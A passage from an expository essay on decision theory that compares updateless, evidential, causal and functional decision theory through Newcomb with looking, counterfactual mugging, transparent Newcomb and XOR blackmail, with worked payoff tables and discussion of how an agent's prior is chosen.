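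Looking and then one-boxing ties for the highest policy-evidential value, but it isn't time-consistent, because the agent would change its mind after looking. The only time-consistent policy that involves looking is to look and then two-box, which is worth $11,000. The policy-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed, while the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000.

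### Why this is not UEDT

At the first step, before any history exists, the policy-evidential value of a policy is its expected utility under the prior, conditional on following it throughout. A UEDT agent that interpreted "following the policy" in the same way would calculate the same numbers as in the policy-evidential column. The theories differ later because the policy-evidential agent recalculates after every percept, conditioning on its current history as well. Once it has seen a full box, the probability that the box is full is 1 under every policy, so its choice no longer provides evidence about the contents and affects only whether it gets the extra $1,000.

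A UEDT agent always uses its original comparison of policies. One-boxing is worth $990,000 whether or not the agent looks first, so it is indifferent to looking and would pay nothing to keep the box closed. If it looks, it takes only the opaque box, whether or not it sees money inside. Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent sees the contents without choosing to look, raises the same issue.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility they obtain, and say that the winning response to Newcomb with looking is to be indifferent to looking and then one-box. UEDT gives this response, but none of their three theories does. They also count petting the kitten as the winning move in the one-step toxoplasmosis problem. UEDT does no better than EDT on that problem if the policy of petting is evidence of infection under UEDT's prior.

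## Counterfactual mugging and the choice of prior

In Newcomb with looking, an agent's policy is evidence about what it will find in the box. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines what the agent sees, and the agent's policy is not evidence about how the coin lands. UEDT and EDT still lead to different choices, and a UEDT agent's choice depends on the probability its prior gives to each side of the coin.

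### Paying on tails

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. You first hear about the game after the toss and will never play it again, so paying can't benefit you later.

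You have a choice only on tails, so there are two policies:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

A UEDT agent pays. An EDT agent conditions on tails before comparing its options, so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and it refuses. A CDT agent also refuses. Before the toss, either agent would have committed to paying if it could. LessWrong's wiki article on the problem reports general agreement on this point. The dispute is over whether an agent should pay if it never had the chance to commit.

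In the market-crashing virus case, the agent's policy affects how likely it is to face the virus. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy for tails affects what happens on heads, because the agent gets the prize on heads only if it would have paid on tails. The agent therefore never pays and gets the prize in the same outcome.

Scott Garrabrant devised a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it. Player B can predict A's strategy but can't watch A after the draw. B states the probability p that the card is high, and A loses p² dollars. A can show a low card and lose nothing. But if A always shows low cards, B knows that any hidden card is high, so A loses $1 on every high card, or $0.50 on average. If A never shows a card, B always answers 1/2 and A loses $0.25 every time. Under UEDT,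 A keeps even a low card hidden. Garrabrant prefers this game because the mugging feels like a trick, whereas here A creates the situation by wanting to withhold information.

### When the policy of paying is better

Let p be the probability that Omega asks for money, c the cost of paying and R the prize. The policy of paying is worth (1 − p)R − pc and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so paying is better when

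p < R / (R + c)

With Nesov's amounts, the threshold is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. Even if the coin landed tails 95% of the time, the policy of paying would be worth $405. With a fair coin, paying is the better policy as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

Once an agent has updated on tails, its p is 1, which is above the threshold for any finite prize. A UEDT agent therefore needs some other p. The 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asked where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. Nesov's agent learned about the game and the result at the same moment, so it never had beliefs that included the rules and left the result open. This makes it hard to identify the 0.5 with the agent's probability before the toss, which would be the natural answer.

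Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) notes that counterfactual mugging starts with the coin already on tails, and anyone applying UDT has to construct a prior in which it could have landed either way. Demski adds that no coin is "really fair", since each toss lands on one side or the other and the 50–50 odds only describe someone's uncertainty. The most accurate prior would give tails a probability of 1, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. If 0.5 is the right probability, then, it must be justified by something other than accuracy.

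### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

The choice of prior matters much less in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant suggested independently by Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
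|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

Whichever way the coin falls, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 and an agent that never pays ends up with nothing, so we can tell that always paying is better without assigning the coin a probability. In the original problem, the payer comes out ahead only on heads.

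The prior still matters when it is extreme. If an agent's prior probability of tails is above 100/101, its best policy is to pay only on heads, because it then almost certainly collects $10,000 without paying. Nesov's problem has the same threshold.

Some EDT agents would also pay here. Suppose an agent sees heads and regards its response as evidence of how it would have responded to tails. Paying is then worth the $100 if it raises by more than one percentage point the probability that the agent would also have paid on tails. An agent that knows it treats heads and tails alike easily meets this condition. So the variant is a stronger argument against ignoring the other outcome of the coin flip than against EDT itself.

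### A coin with an unknown bias

Demski and colleagues changed the mugging so that Omega gives the agent evidence about the coin by showing it some demonstration flips before the one that counts. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails, so the threshold is 100/110 = 10/11. The coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

In Version A, if the coin lands tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the flips it actually saw. An agent that has seen h heads in n flips assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. After nine heads in ten flips this is 10/12, or about 0.83, and the best policy is to pay. After ten heads in ten flips it is 11/12, or about 0.92, and the best policy is to refuse.

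In Version B, Omega disregards the flips the agent happened to see. It gives the $100 with the probability that the agent would have paid, counting every series of flips the agent might have seen. If Omega weights each series s by its probability given that the final flip is heads, the value of a policy is

Σ P(s | heads) × (0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10)

where the sum runs over the series after which the agent pays. Every term is positive, so the best policy is to pay whatever the demonstration flips show. Paying after ten heads in a row adds $7.50 to the policy's expected value in Version B. In Version A it would subtract about 8 cents.

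Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT 1.1 agent responds to evidence exactly when Omega's hypothetical reasoning takes it into account. Omega considers the demonstration flips only in Version A, so the agent responds to them only in that version. Omega ignores the final flip in both versions, and so does the agent. The agent uses the same prior throughout. It responds to the demonstration flips in Version A only because that policy has the highest expected utility under this prior.

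A bad prior therefore does far more damage in Version B. For example, an agent's prior might give heads an average probability of 0.95 without ruling out any bias. In Version A, the demonstration flips can correct its estimate. In Version B, it values the policy of paying at 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so it refuses to pay even after a thousand flips split evenly between heads and tails.

### Which beliefs count as the prior

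An agent could use its earliest beliefs as its prior. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, describes a week of conversations in which updateless decision theorists disagreed about how far back an agent should go. Wyeth thinks the original view was that it should go back as far as possible, even to before it existed, because someone may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth doubts that an agent could safely keep such an early prior unless the prior amounted to near-perfect knowledge. For a person, going back to the beginning could mean living by childhood beliefs they gave up long ago.

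The agent could instead use the beliefs it had when it adopted the rule. It would know a good deal about the world and would still pay in muggings it learned about later. But its choices would depend on whether it learned the result of the coin flip before or after adopting the rule. An agent that adopted UEDT on Monday would pay if it learned on Tuesday that the coin had landed tails, but would refuse if it had learned this on Sunday, even though it would have the same information by Wednesday either way. Wyeth prefers a closely related approach, in which an EDT agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future. This agent should do well in the Newcomblike problems it anticipates. Wyeth concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself might do so as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing.

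Most discussions of the mugging implicitly use a third candidate, an idealized state in which the agent knows the rules but not the result. The agent may never have been in this state, so someone has to specify which facts it excludes. Excluding the coin's result gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. It is much less clear whether the agent should also forget that it lives on Earth, or which laws of logic it should remember. A policy that looks best from extreme ignorance could be very strange.

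A UEDT agent may refuse to pay Omega simply because it does not update on having met Omega. A reader of Nesov's post proposed No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − q), and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × q. If q is above 99/299, or about 33%, a UEDT agent refuses to pay even when it is certain that it has met Omega. Other readers replied that a being that does the opposite is just as likely as No-mega, so the two should roughly cancel.

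They need not cancel in a particular agent's prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update as EDT and CDT agents do. With Nesov's amounts, the agent refuses to pay on Earth if the lizards' reward is more than $4,950. Even if the prior chance of Lizard World is one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to make the agent refuse. Living on Earth for decades makes no difference, because the agent never revises the probability it uses to compare policies.

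This is a problem for any agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in. Such an agent needs a broad prior that gives weight to many possible worlds, and these are likely to include something like Lizard World. Claims that UDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging depend on the assumption that nothing else in the prior interferes, which Demski regards as a large assumption.

In the essay *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts the need for a prior as a drawback of UDT. EDT and CDT agents need only their current beliefs (and, for CDT, causal information), whereas a UDT agent also needs a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. Demski thinks this is a minor drawback for agents whose design already includes a prior, such as idealized Bayesian learners. It is a bigger one for agents whose basic concepts change over time, since their earlier beliefs may not be about the same possibilities.

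### What a fixed prior costs

Critics of updatelessness argue from such cases that information helps an agent choose well in its current situation, but when its choices depend on that information, anyone who can predict the agent may be able to exploit the dependence. They conclude that an agent must give up some benefits of learning to gain the benefits of being predictably unmoved by information, and that its prior determines where it makes this trade.

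The game of Chicken shows both the benefit and the risk of being updateless. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, avoids a crash, but a rival who foresees this will keep going and win. A driver who is known to keep going no matter what can make the rival swerve. But if two updateless drivers each start out confident that the other will swerve, they both keep going and crash.

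A predictor could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless about that information.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that the agent never has to avoid learning anything, because it can take in every fact and respond in the way that is best by its prior, as it does with the demonstration flips in Version A. The policies it compares include the one an updating agent would follow, so by its own prior it can't do worse than that agent. The critics accept this but object that the prior has to determine in advance which facts the agent should respond to, and no rule for doing so works for every prior. An agent whose prior is wrong about its rivals will keep to a policy that it would have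 rejected if it had known more.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent faces cases like Version B. As Demski and colleagues note, an agent still acts as if it had updated wherever its response to one observation has almost no effect on what happens under the others. Most everyday decisions seem to meet this condition. The critics worry mainly about dealings between agents that can predict one another, where it often fails.

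Demski's 2024 essay also describes a mugging that never ends. Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, explaining that it is still using the original toss. On heads, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If utility is linear in money, the calculation is the same every week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

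An agent could avoid this by always comparing policies using older beliefs, such as those it held a year ago. It pays for the first year and then stops, because by then its year-old beliefs include the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying. The delay also eventually frees the agent from Lizard World. But it makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, since at the start the agent would prefer to keep paying after the first year. Demski doesn't fully endorse the delay, and uses it mainly to show that UDT and learning can conflict.

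### Revising the prior without updating

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a more selective kind of revision, for cases where an agent discovers possibilities it had never thought of, such as a rule of a board game learned halfway through. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the best policy under that prior, without conditioning on what it has observed. It still pays in counterfactual mugging, because tails was always one of the possibilities.

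Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she keeps going, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor keeps going. Alice then thinks for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and keep going whatever she plans. If she decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability of C, her original plan was worth −10C, and a plan to swerve when the predictor keeps going was worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if C is above 1/10.

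A normal predictor can exploit this by deliberately not swerving, which makes Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. Alice then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They favor following that policy, even though it is sometimes exploitable.

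Their proposal takes a method for setting priors as given. One popular idea is that when an agent discovers a new possibility, it should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged, but critics have pointed out that the discovery may be evidence about them. Demski gives another reason for revising a prior. Suppose we wanted to build an AI that used our prior, but we had only narrowed that prior down to two candidates and couldn't tell which was right. We would want the AI to find out and use the right one, rather than stay updateless about the question. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

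Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing one. In its example, a machine considers it equally likely that people want puppies or rainbows, and will soon learn which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people there want rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The best policy depends on whether people care only about their own world or also want their preferred thing made in the world where people have the other preference.

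| Policy | Only their own world matters | Both possible worlds matter |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to want | 95 | 95 |

If both worlds matter, an updateless machine makes rainbows even when it has learned that people want puppies. Demski's solution treats the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. The fallback is what an updating agent would do, and the machine chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. In this example, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, so the machine keeps to the fallback and makes what people turn out to want. An ordinary updateless machine could choose the same policy if its prior for rainbows were 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50%. Demski calls a prior reached by bargaining "fair", in contrast to the agent's "honest" prior.

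One reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the machine should make rainbows, because they are easier to maximize. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds described people's preferences. But if the odds describe uncertainty about what people value, a machine that always makes rainbows risks ignoring those values completely. The procedure also fails when one hypothesis values exactly the opposite of another. No policy can benefit both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero, even for a policy that would help every other hypothesis.

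In counterfactual mugging, the result of bargaining depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes of the coin flip, there is nothing to bargain over, and the agent pays because the expected gain is $4,950. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses because paying loses $100 and gains nothing under the tails hypothesis. With the same division, the agent does pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, because the gain is $9,900 under both hypotheses.

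## Transparent Newcomb and observations ruled out by the agent's own policy

In transparent Newcomb, unlike in counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy largely determines what the agent sees. If the predictor is good enough, a policy can rule out an observation that it includes a response to. That response can still determine how much money the agent gets, even though the agent never makes the observation.

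### Taking both boxes

As in Newcomb's problem, the agent can take one box or two, but it can see into both. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the large box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, attribute the problem to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*.

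As in Newcomb with looking, an EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents and affects only whether it gets the extra $1,000. CDT agents also take both. Yudkowsky and Soares say the most common view is that taking both boxes is rational, and Schwarz defends taking both because it guarantees an extra $1,000.

The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so an EDT agent usually finds the large box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent wins $11,000 on average. As MacDermott and colleagues observe, the argument that one-boxers end up rich counts against EDT here. If an EDT agent could commit in advance to taking only the large box if it saw that box full, its expected winnings would rise to $990,010.

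### The four policies

The agent compares four policies. Let p be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts the agent's response to a full box, whatever that response is. The large box is then full with probability p if the agent's policy is to one-box on seeing it full, and with probability 1 − p if its policy is to two-box.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected utility | At p = 0.99 |
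|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | 1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | 1,001,000(1 − p) | $10,010 |

In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Dawn Drescher (2022) calls an agent with the top-row policy a conformist, because it does what the predictor appears to have expected, given the boxes. Drescher calls an agent with the bottom-row policy a rebel.

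A UEDT agent is a conformist, meaning that it takes only the large box if that box is full and both boxes if it is empty. Planning to take the $1,000 when the large box is empty adds just $10 to the policy's value, because the agent sees an empty box only 1% of the time.

To find how accurate the predictor must be, we can compare the conformist with an agent that always takes both boxes. Both get $1,000 when the large box is empty. When it is full, both get the million, but the conformist leaves the $1,000 behind. The conformist's advantage is therefore

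1,000,000(2p − 1) − 1,000p

This is positive when p is above 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50025, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold in the original problem is slightly higher, at 0.5005, because a one-boxer there gives up the $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is full.

An agent that chooses one response at a time reaches the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares show this for functional decision theory, under which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. Let q be the agent's probability that it would take both boxes if it saw an empty box. One-boxing on a full box is then worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q, so one-boxing is better for every value of q. A wrong guess about its other response therefore can't lead the agent to the wrong choice here, although it could in the button experiment.

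Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take the agent to the city only if the agent is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an EDT or CDT agent has no reason to pay, so the driver usually leaves it behind. The policy of paying is worth

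0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

and the policy of refusing is worth −$990,000. If we add $1,001,000 to both figures, we get $990,010 and $11,000, the values for the conformist and for the agent that always takes both boxes. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the full box. Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the descriptions are responsible, since the unclaimed $1,000 is vivid in one story and the agent betrays its rescuer in the other.

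### What the predictor forecasts

The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, which can differ from what the agent ends up doing. In some versions of the problem, the predictor instead forecasts the agent's actual choice and fills the box if it expects one-boxing. No predictor can then be accurate about a rebel. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box and the rebel two-boxes. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the rebel one-boxes.

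A conformist poses a different problem. Either forecast would come true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine how often a conformist finds the box full. In the model of Newcomb with looking, full and empty boxes had equal prior odds, which settled this.

Meacham dealt with such cases by forbidding these policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to allow any policy and to treat the forecast as depending on the policy instead of the act. The forecast can then influence the act, through what the agent sees, without the act having to influence the forecast. Under the standard rule, for example, the predictor expects a rebel to take both boxes on seeing the large one full, so it leaves that box empty. The rebel then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what the rebel would do on seeing a full box.

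### A perfect predictor

If the predictor never errs, the two policies that one-box when the large box is full are each worth $1,000,000. Always taking both boxes is worth $1,000, and the rebel's policy is worth nothing. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full never sees it full, because the predictor leaves it empty in response to that part of the policy, even though the agent never acts on it.

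An agent whose policy is to one-box on a full box never sees an empty one. The policy's entry for an empty box makes no difference, because neither the agent nor the predictor ever uses it. UEDT therefore permits either response to an empty box. If the predictor has any chance of making a mistake, UEDT favors taking the $1,000 when the box is empty.

A policy needs an entry for every possible observation, including those the agent will never make. Which observations the agent makes depends on its policy, so it can't drop any of them before comparing policies. Without an entry for a full box, the predictor would also have no response to forecast. The problem's description then wouldn't determine whether the box is full, and the policy would have no definite expected utility.

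The predictor examines an observation counterfactual, a statement of what the agent would do on seeing a given observation. This statement has a truth value even when the agent never makes the observation. If the agent is a program, the predictor can check the statement by running the program on an input that represents a full box. The program returns an output for that input even if it never receives it outside the predictor's test. The post *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* uses this point to explain how a predictor can simulate an impossible situation. A perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would take both boxes, but it can still run that agent's program on an input that represents a full box.

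The same post points out that the problem is trivial when read literally. If the agent really sees a full box and the predictor is perfect, the agent is certain to take one box, so the probability EDT needs to evaluate two-boxing is undefined. The post restores the choice by assuming only that either the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates it seeing one. A UEDT agent doesn't need this change because it compares policies using a prior that leaves open what it will see.

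An agent that learned only from experience could be wrong about entries in its own policy. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski considers a learning agent that faces a perfect predictor many times. The agent sees a full box only in rounds where it one-boxes, so it becomes almost certain that it one-boxes whenever it sees a full box. It can reach this conclusion even if it would normally take both, because the predictor leaves the box empty in every round where it would do so, and the agent never observes what the copy tested by the predictor did.

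Demski argues that the agent nevertheless has the data it needs. It can run its own program on the missing observation and record what the program does. It can also notice that the box is empty in rounds when the program would have taken both boxes. Demski had not found an algorithm that combined the two kinds of data.

### When the predictor consults other responses

The predictor could consult the agent's response to an empty box instead, or require one-boxing in both cases. Suppose that under each rule the predictor correctly judges whether the agent meets the condition 99% of the time. The four policies then have these values:

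| Policy | Must one-box if full | Must one-box if empty | Must one-box in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Always one | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |

Consider a version in which the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the large box empty. A UEDT agent then adopts the policy of taking only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. With a perfect predictor, the agent never sees the large box empty, so it always takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

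If the predictor fills the large box only when it predicts that the agent would one-box whether it saw the box full or empty, the agent's best policy is always to one-box. A UEDT agent therefore takes only the large box even when it can see that the box is empty. With a perfect predictor, it never sees an empty box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, about ten in every thousand UEDT agents find the large box empty, take it anyway, and get nothing, leaving $1,000 in the other box. An EDT agent in their position would take the $1,000.

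Planning to take the $1,000 when the box is empty would add $10 to the expected payoff if the box were full as often as it is under always one-boxing. But the plan makes the predictor leave the box empty 99% of the time, which lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $10,990. Always one-boxing is the best policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in the original problem.

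An agent that chooses one response at a time can also get stuck taking both boxes in this version. Always taking both is worth $11,000. One-boxing only when the box is full lowers the value to $10,990, and one-boxing only when it is empty lowers it to $10,010. So a UDT 1.0 agent that is certain it would take both boxes after the other observation will take both after this one. However, the agent must be nearly certain. If it treats its two responses as independent, it will one-box on a full box when it gives itself more than about a 1 in 98,000 chance of one-boxing on an empty one. It will one-box on an empty box when it gives itself more than about a 1 in 990 chance of one-boxing on a full one.

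### The agent as a possible simulation

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes how an agent can one-box on a full box while still updating on what it sees. In Demski's version, Omega first perfectly simulates the agent facing two full boxes. Omega then fills the real agent's large box only if the simulated agent takes just the large box. An agent that sees a full box could be the simulated one, so it can't be sure that the real box is full.

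With the usual amounts, an EDT agent that cares about the real agent's winnings can reason that if it takes one box, the real agent gets $1,000,000, whether it is itself the real agent or the simulation. If it takes both, the real agent would never see a full box, so it must be the simulation, and the real agent will get only $1,000. It therefore takes one box.

A CDT agent needs to estimate the probability s that it is the simulation. If it is, one-boxing causes the real agent to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If it isn't, one-boxing costs the real agent $1,000. One-boxing is better when

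999,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which holds whenever s is above 0.001. Dawn Drescher likewise argues that the possibility of being in a simulation would make both EDT and CDT agents behave updatelessly.

This approach assumes that the agent could be the predictor's simulation, and that it can't tell from the inside whether it is the simulation or the real agent. The agent must also care about the real agent's money even if it is the simulation, and be able to doubt what it plainly sees. Demski notes that standard models don't allow this doubt, because an agent in such a model treats whatever it observes as true.

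The agent also needs a rule for dividing its probability among its possible locations, and the right rule depends on whether the agent follows EDT or CDT. Demski proposed that either theory, combined with a suitable rule, was equivalent to UDT 1.0. After a comment by Dai, Demski added a correction that the theories differ in how well they help an agent coordinate with itself.

Whether the agent could be the simulation is disputed. The post on the erasure framing calls the idea confused, because a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of a mind that make the decision, not everything else that makes someone who they are. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defends the idea for the original problem, arguing that near-perfect prediction of a person is possible only by simulating the person's thoughts. According to functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on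 what a system does and not on what it is made of, such a simulation would be conscious and couldn't distinguish its experience from a real person's. CDT then recommends one-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, reasoning that only functional or behavioral properties matter. They prove that a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about its location can follow the best policy in many such problems. But they find other problems where no reasonable beliefs about location would always work, because a tiny change in the agent's policy can make the predictor's behavior jump.

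A less accurate predictor might rely on statistical patterns in people's backgrounds instead of simulating anyone. Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. UEDT's recommendation is the same for both methods, provided the agent's policy is equally strong evidence about the forecast. If a statistical predictor forecast responses to a full transparent box with 60% accuracy, one-boxing on a full box and taking both otherwise would be worth $600,400, compared with $401,000 for always taking both. A UEDT agent would take only the full box and leave the $1,000, even if it were certain that it was not a simulation.

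## XOR blackmail and policies that correlate with facts they do not influence

In transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box according to its forecast, so the agent's policy affects how much money is there. In XOR blackmail, the forecast affects only whether the agent gets a letter. She cares most about whether her house has termites, which neither she nor the predictor can influence.

### The letter

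Soares and Fallenstein devised the XOR blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as follows. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 after receiving a letter that explains the whole scheme. The predictor sends the letter if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. Programmers call this kind of "or" XOR. The question is whether she should pay when the letter arrives.

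If the predictor never errs, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, lose $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing |

An EDT agent compares her options after reading the letter, so she considers only the two outcomes in which it arrives. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and she would pay any demand below $1,000,000.

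A UEDT agent compares the two rows. Let q be the prior probability of termites, and suppose it is the same under both policies:

Pay: −1,000(1 − q) − 1,000,000q

Refuse: −1,000,000q

The policy of paying costs $1,000(1 − q) more in expectation than the policy of refusing. At q = 0.01, paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$10,000, so a UEDT agent refuses. If she gets the letter, she knows that she has termites, but she would also have had them under the policy of paying, without getting a letter.

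The gap is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An artificial agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer wants $100 million. The agent loses an average of $100.2 million if its policy is to pay and $0.6 million if its policy is to refuse.

These results don't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time and q is still 0.01. If the agent gets the letter and refuses, her chance of termites is 50% and her expected loss is $500,000. If she pays, her chance of termites is about 0.01% and her expected loss is about $1,102, so an EDT agent still pays. Under the prior, the policy of paying costs about $980 more than refusing and does not lower the chance of termites.

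A CDT agent also refuses, since paying has no effect on the termites. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she has an odd view of what would have happened if she had paid. She thinks she would still have had termites and received the letter, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake.

EDT agents can sometimes avoid bad choices through self-knowledge, as in the tickle defense, but that doesn't help here. Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017) shows why with a model in which what the agent would do on seeing the letter is independent of the disaster, and the two together determine whether the letter is sent. Once the agent knows it was sent, she knows that either she pays or the disaster has happened, but not both. Paying therefore implies that there is no disaster, and refusing implies that there is one. This is true even if she knows her own policy, provided she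 occasionally departs from it at random. Demski had hoped to show that EDT and CDT agree for agents who know themselves well enough, but became much less optimistic because of this case.

### Links that come from updating

Conditioning on the letter makes two independent facts dependent, and a UEDT agent doesn't pay because she doesn't condition on it. The same thing happens in a betting problem by Frank Arntzenius, which Meacham (2010) discusses in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

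An EDT agent who hears that she will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, so she bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2, so she also bets on the Red Sox. She loses an average of $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. A UEDT agent does the same, because under the prior her betting policy is no evidence about who will win, and always betting on the Yankees has an expected value of $0.70 a game.

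Such cases weaken the argument that EDT must be right because EDT agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another case, a series of choices in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. Weatherson adds that for almost any two theories there are cases that favor each, so success in one family of problems doesn't show much.

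Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case against EDT that didn't need an exotic predictor. John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They put him through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

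John's probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Paying makes red lights more common whichever way the coin landed, so seeing one is weaker evidence of tails. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays. Isaacs and Levinstein object that people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. By paying, John only arranges to get bad news more often, which makes each piece of it weaker evidence. They conclude that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, even though Newcomb's problem doesn't show it.

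The figure of 0.867 comes from a version in which a second coin decides which round has a bright light and which has a dim one. This avoids a dispute about how to update on an experience that a person might have twice. On one view, John's probability of torture in the original version is about 84% whether or not he pays, so an EDT agent would keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein say most specialists reject that view.

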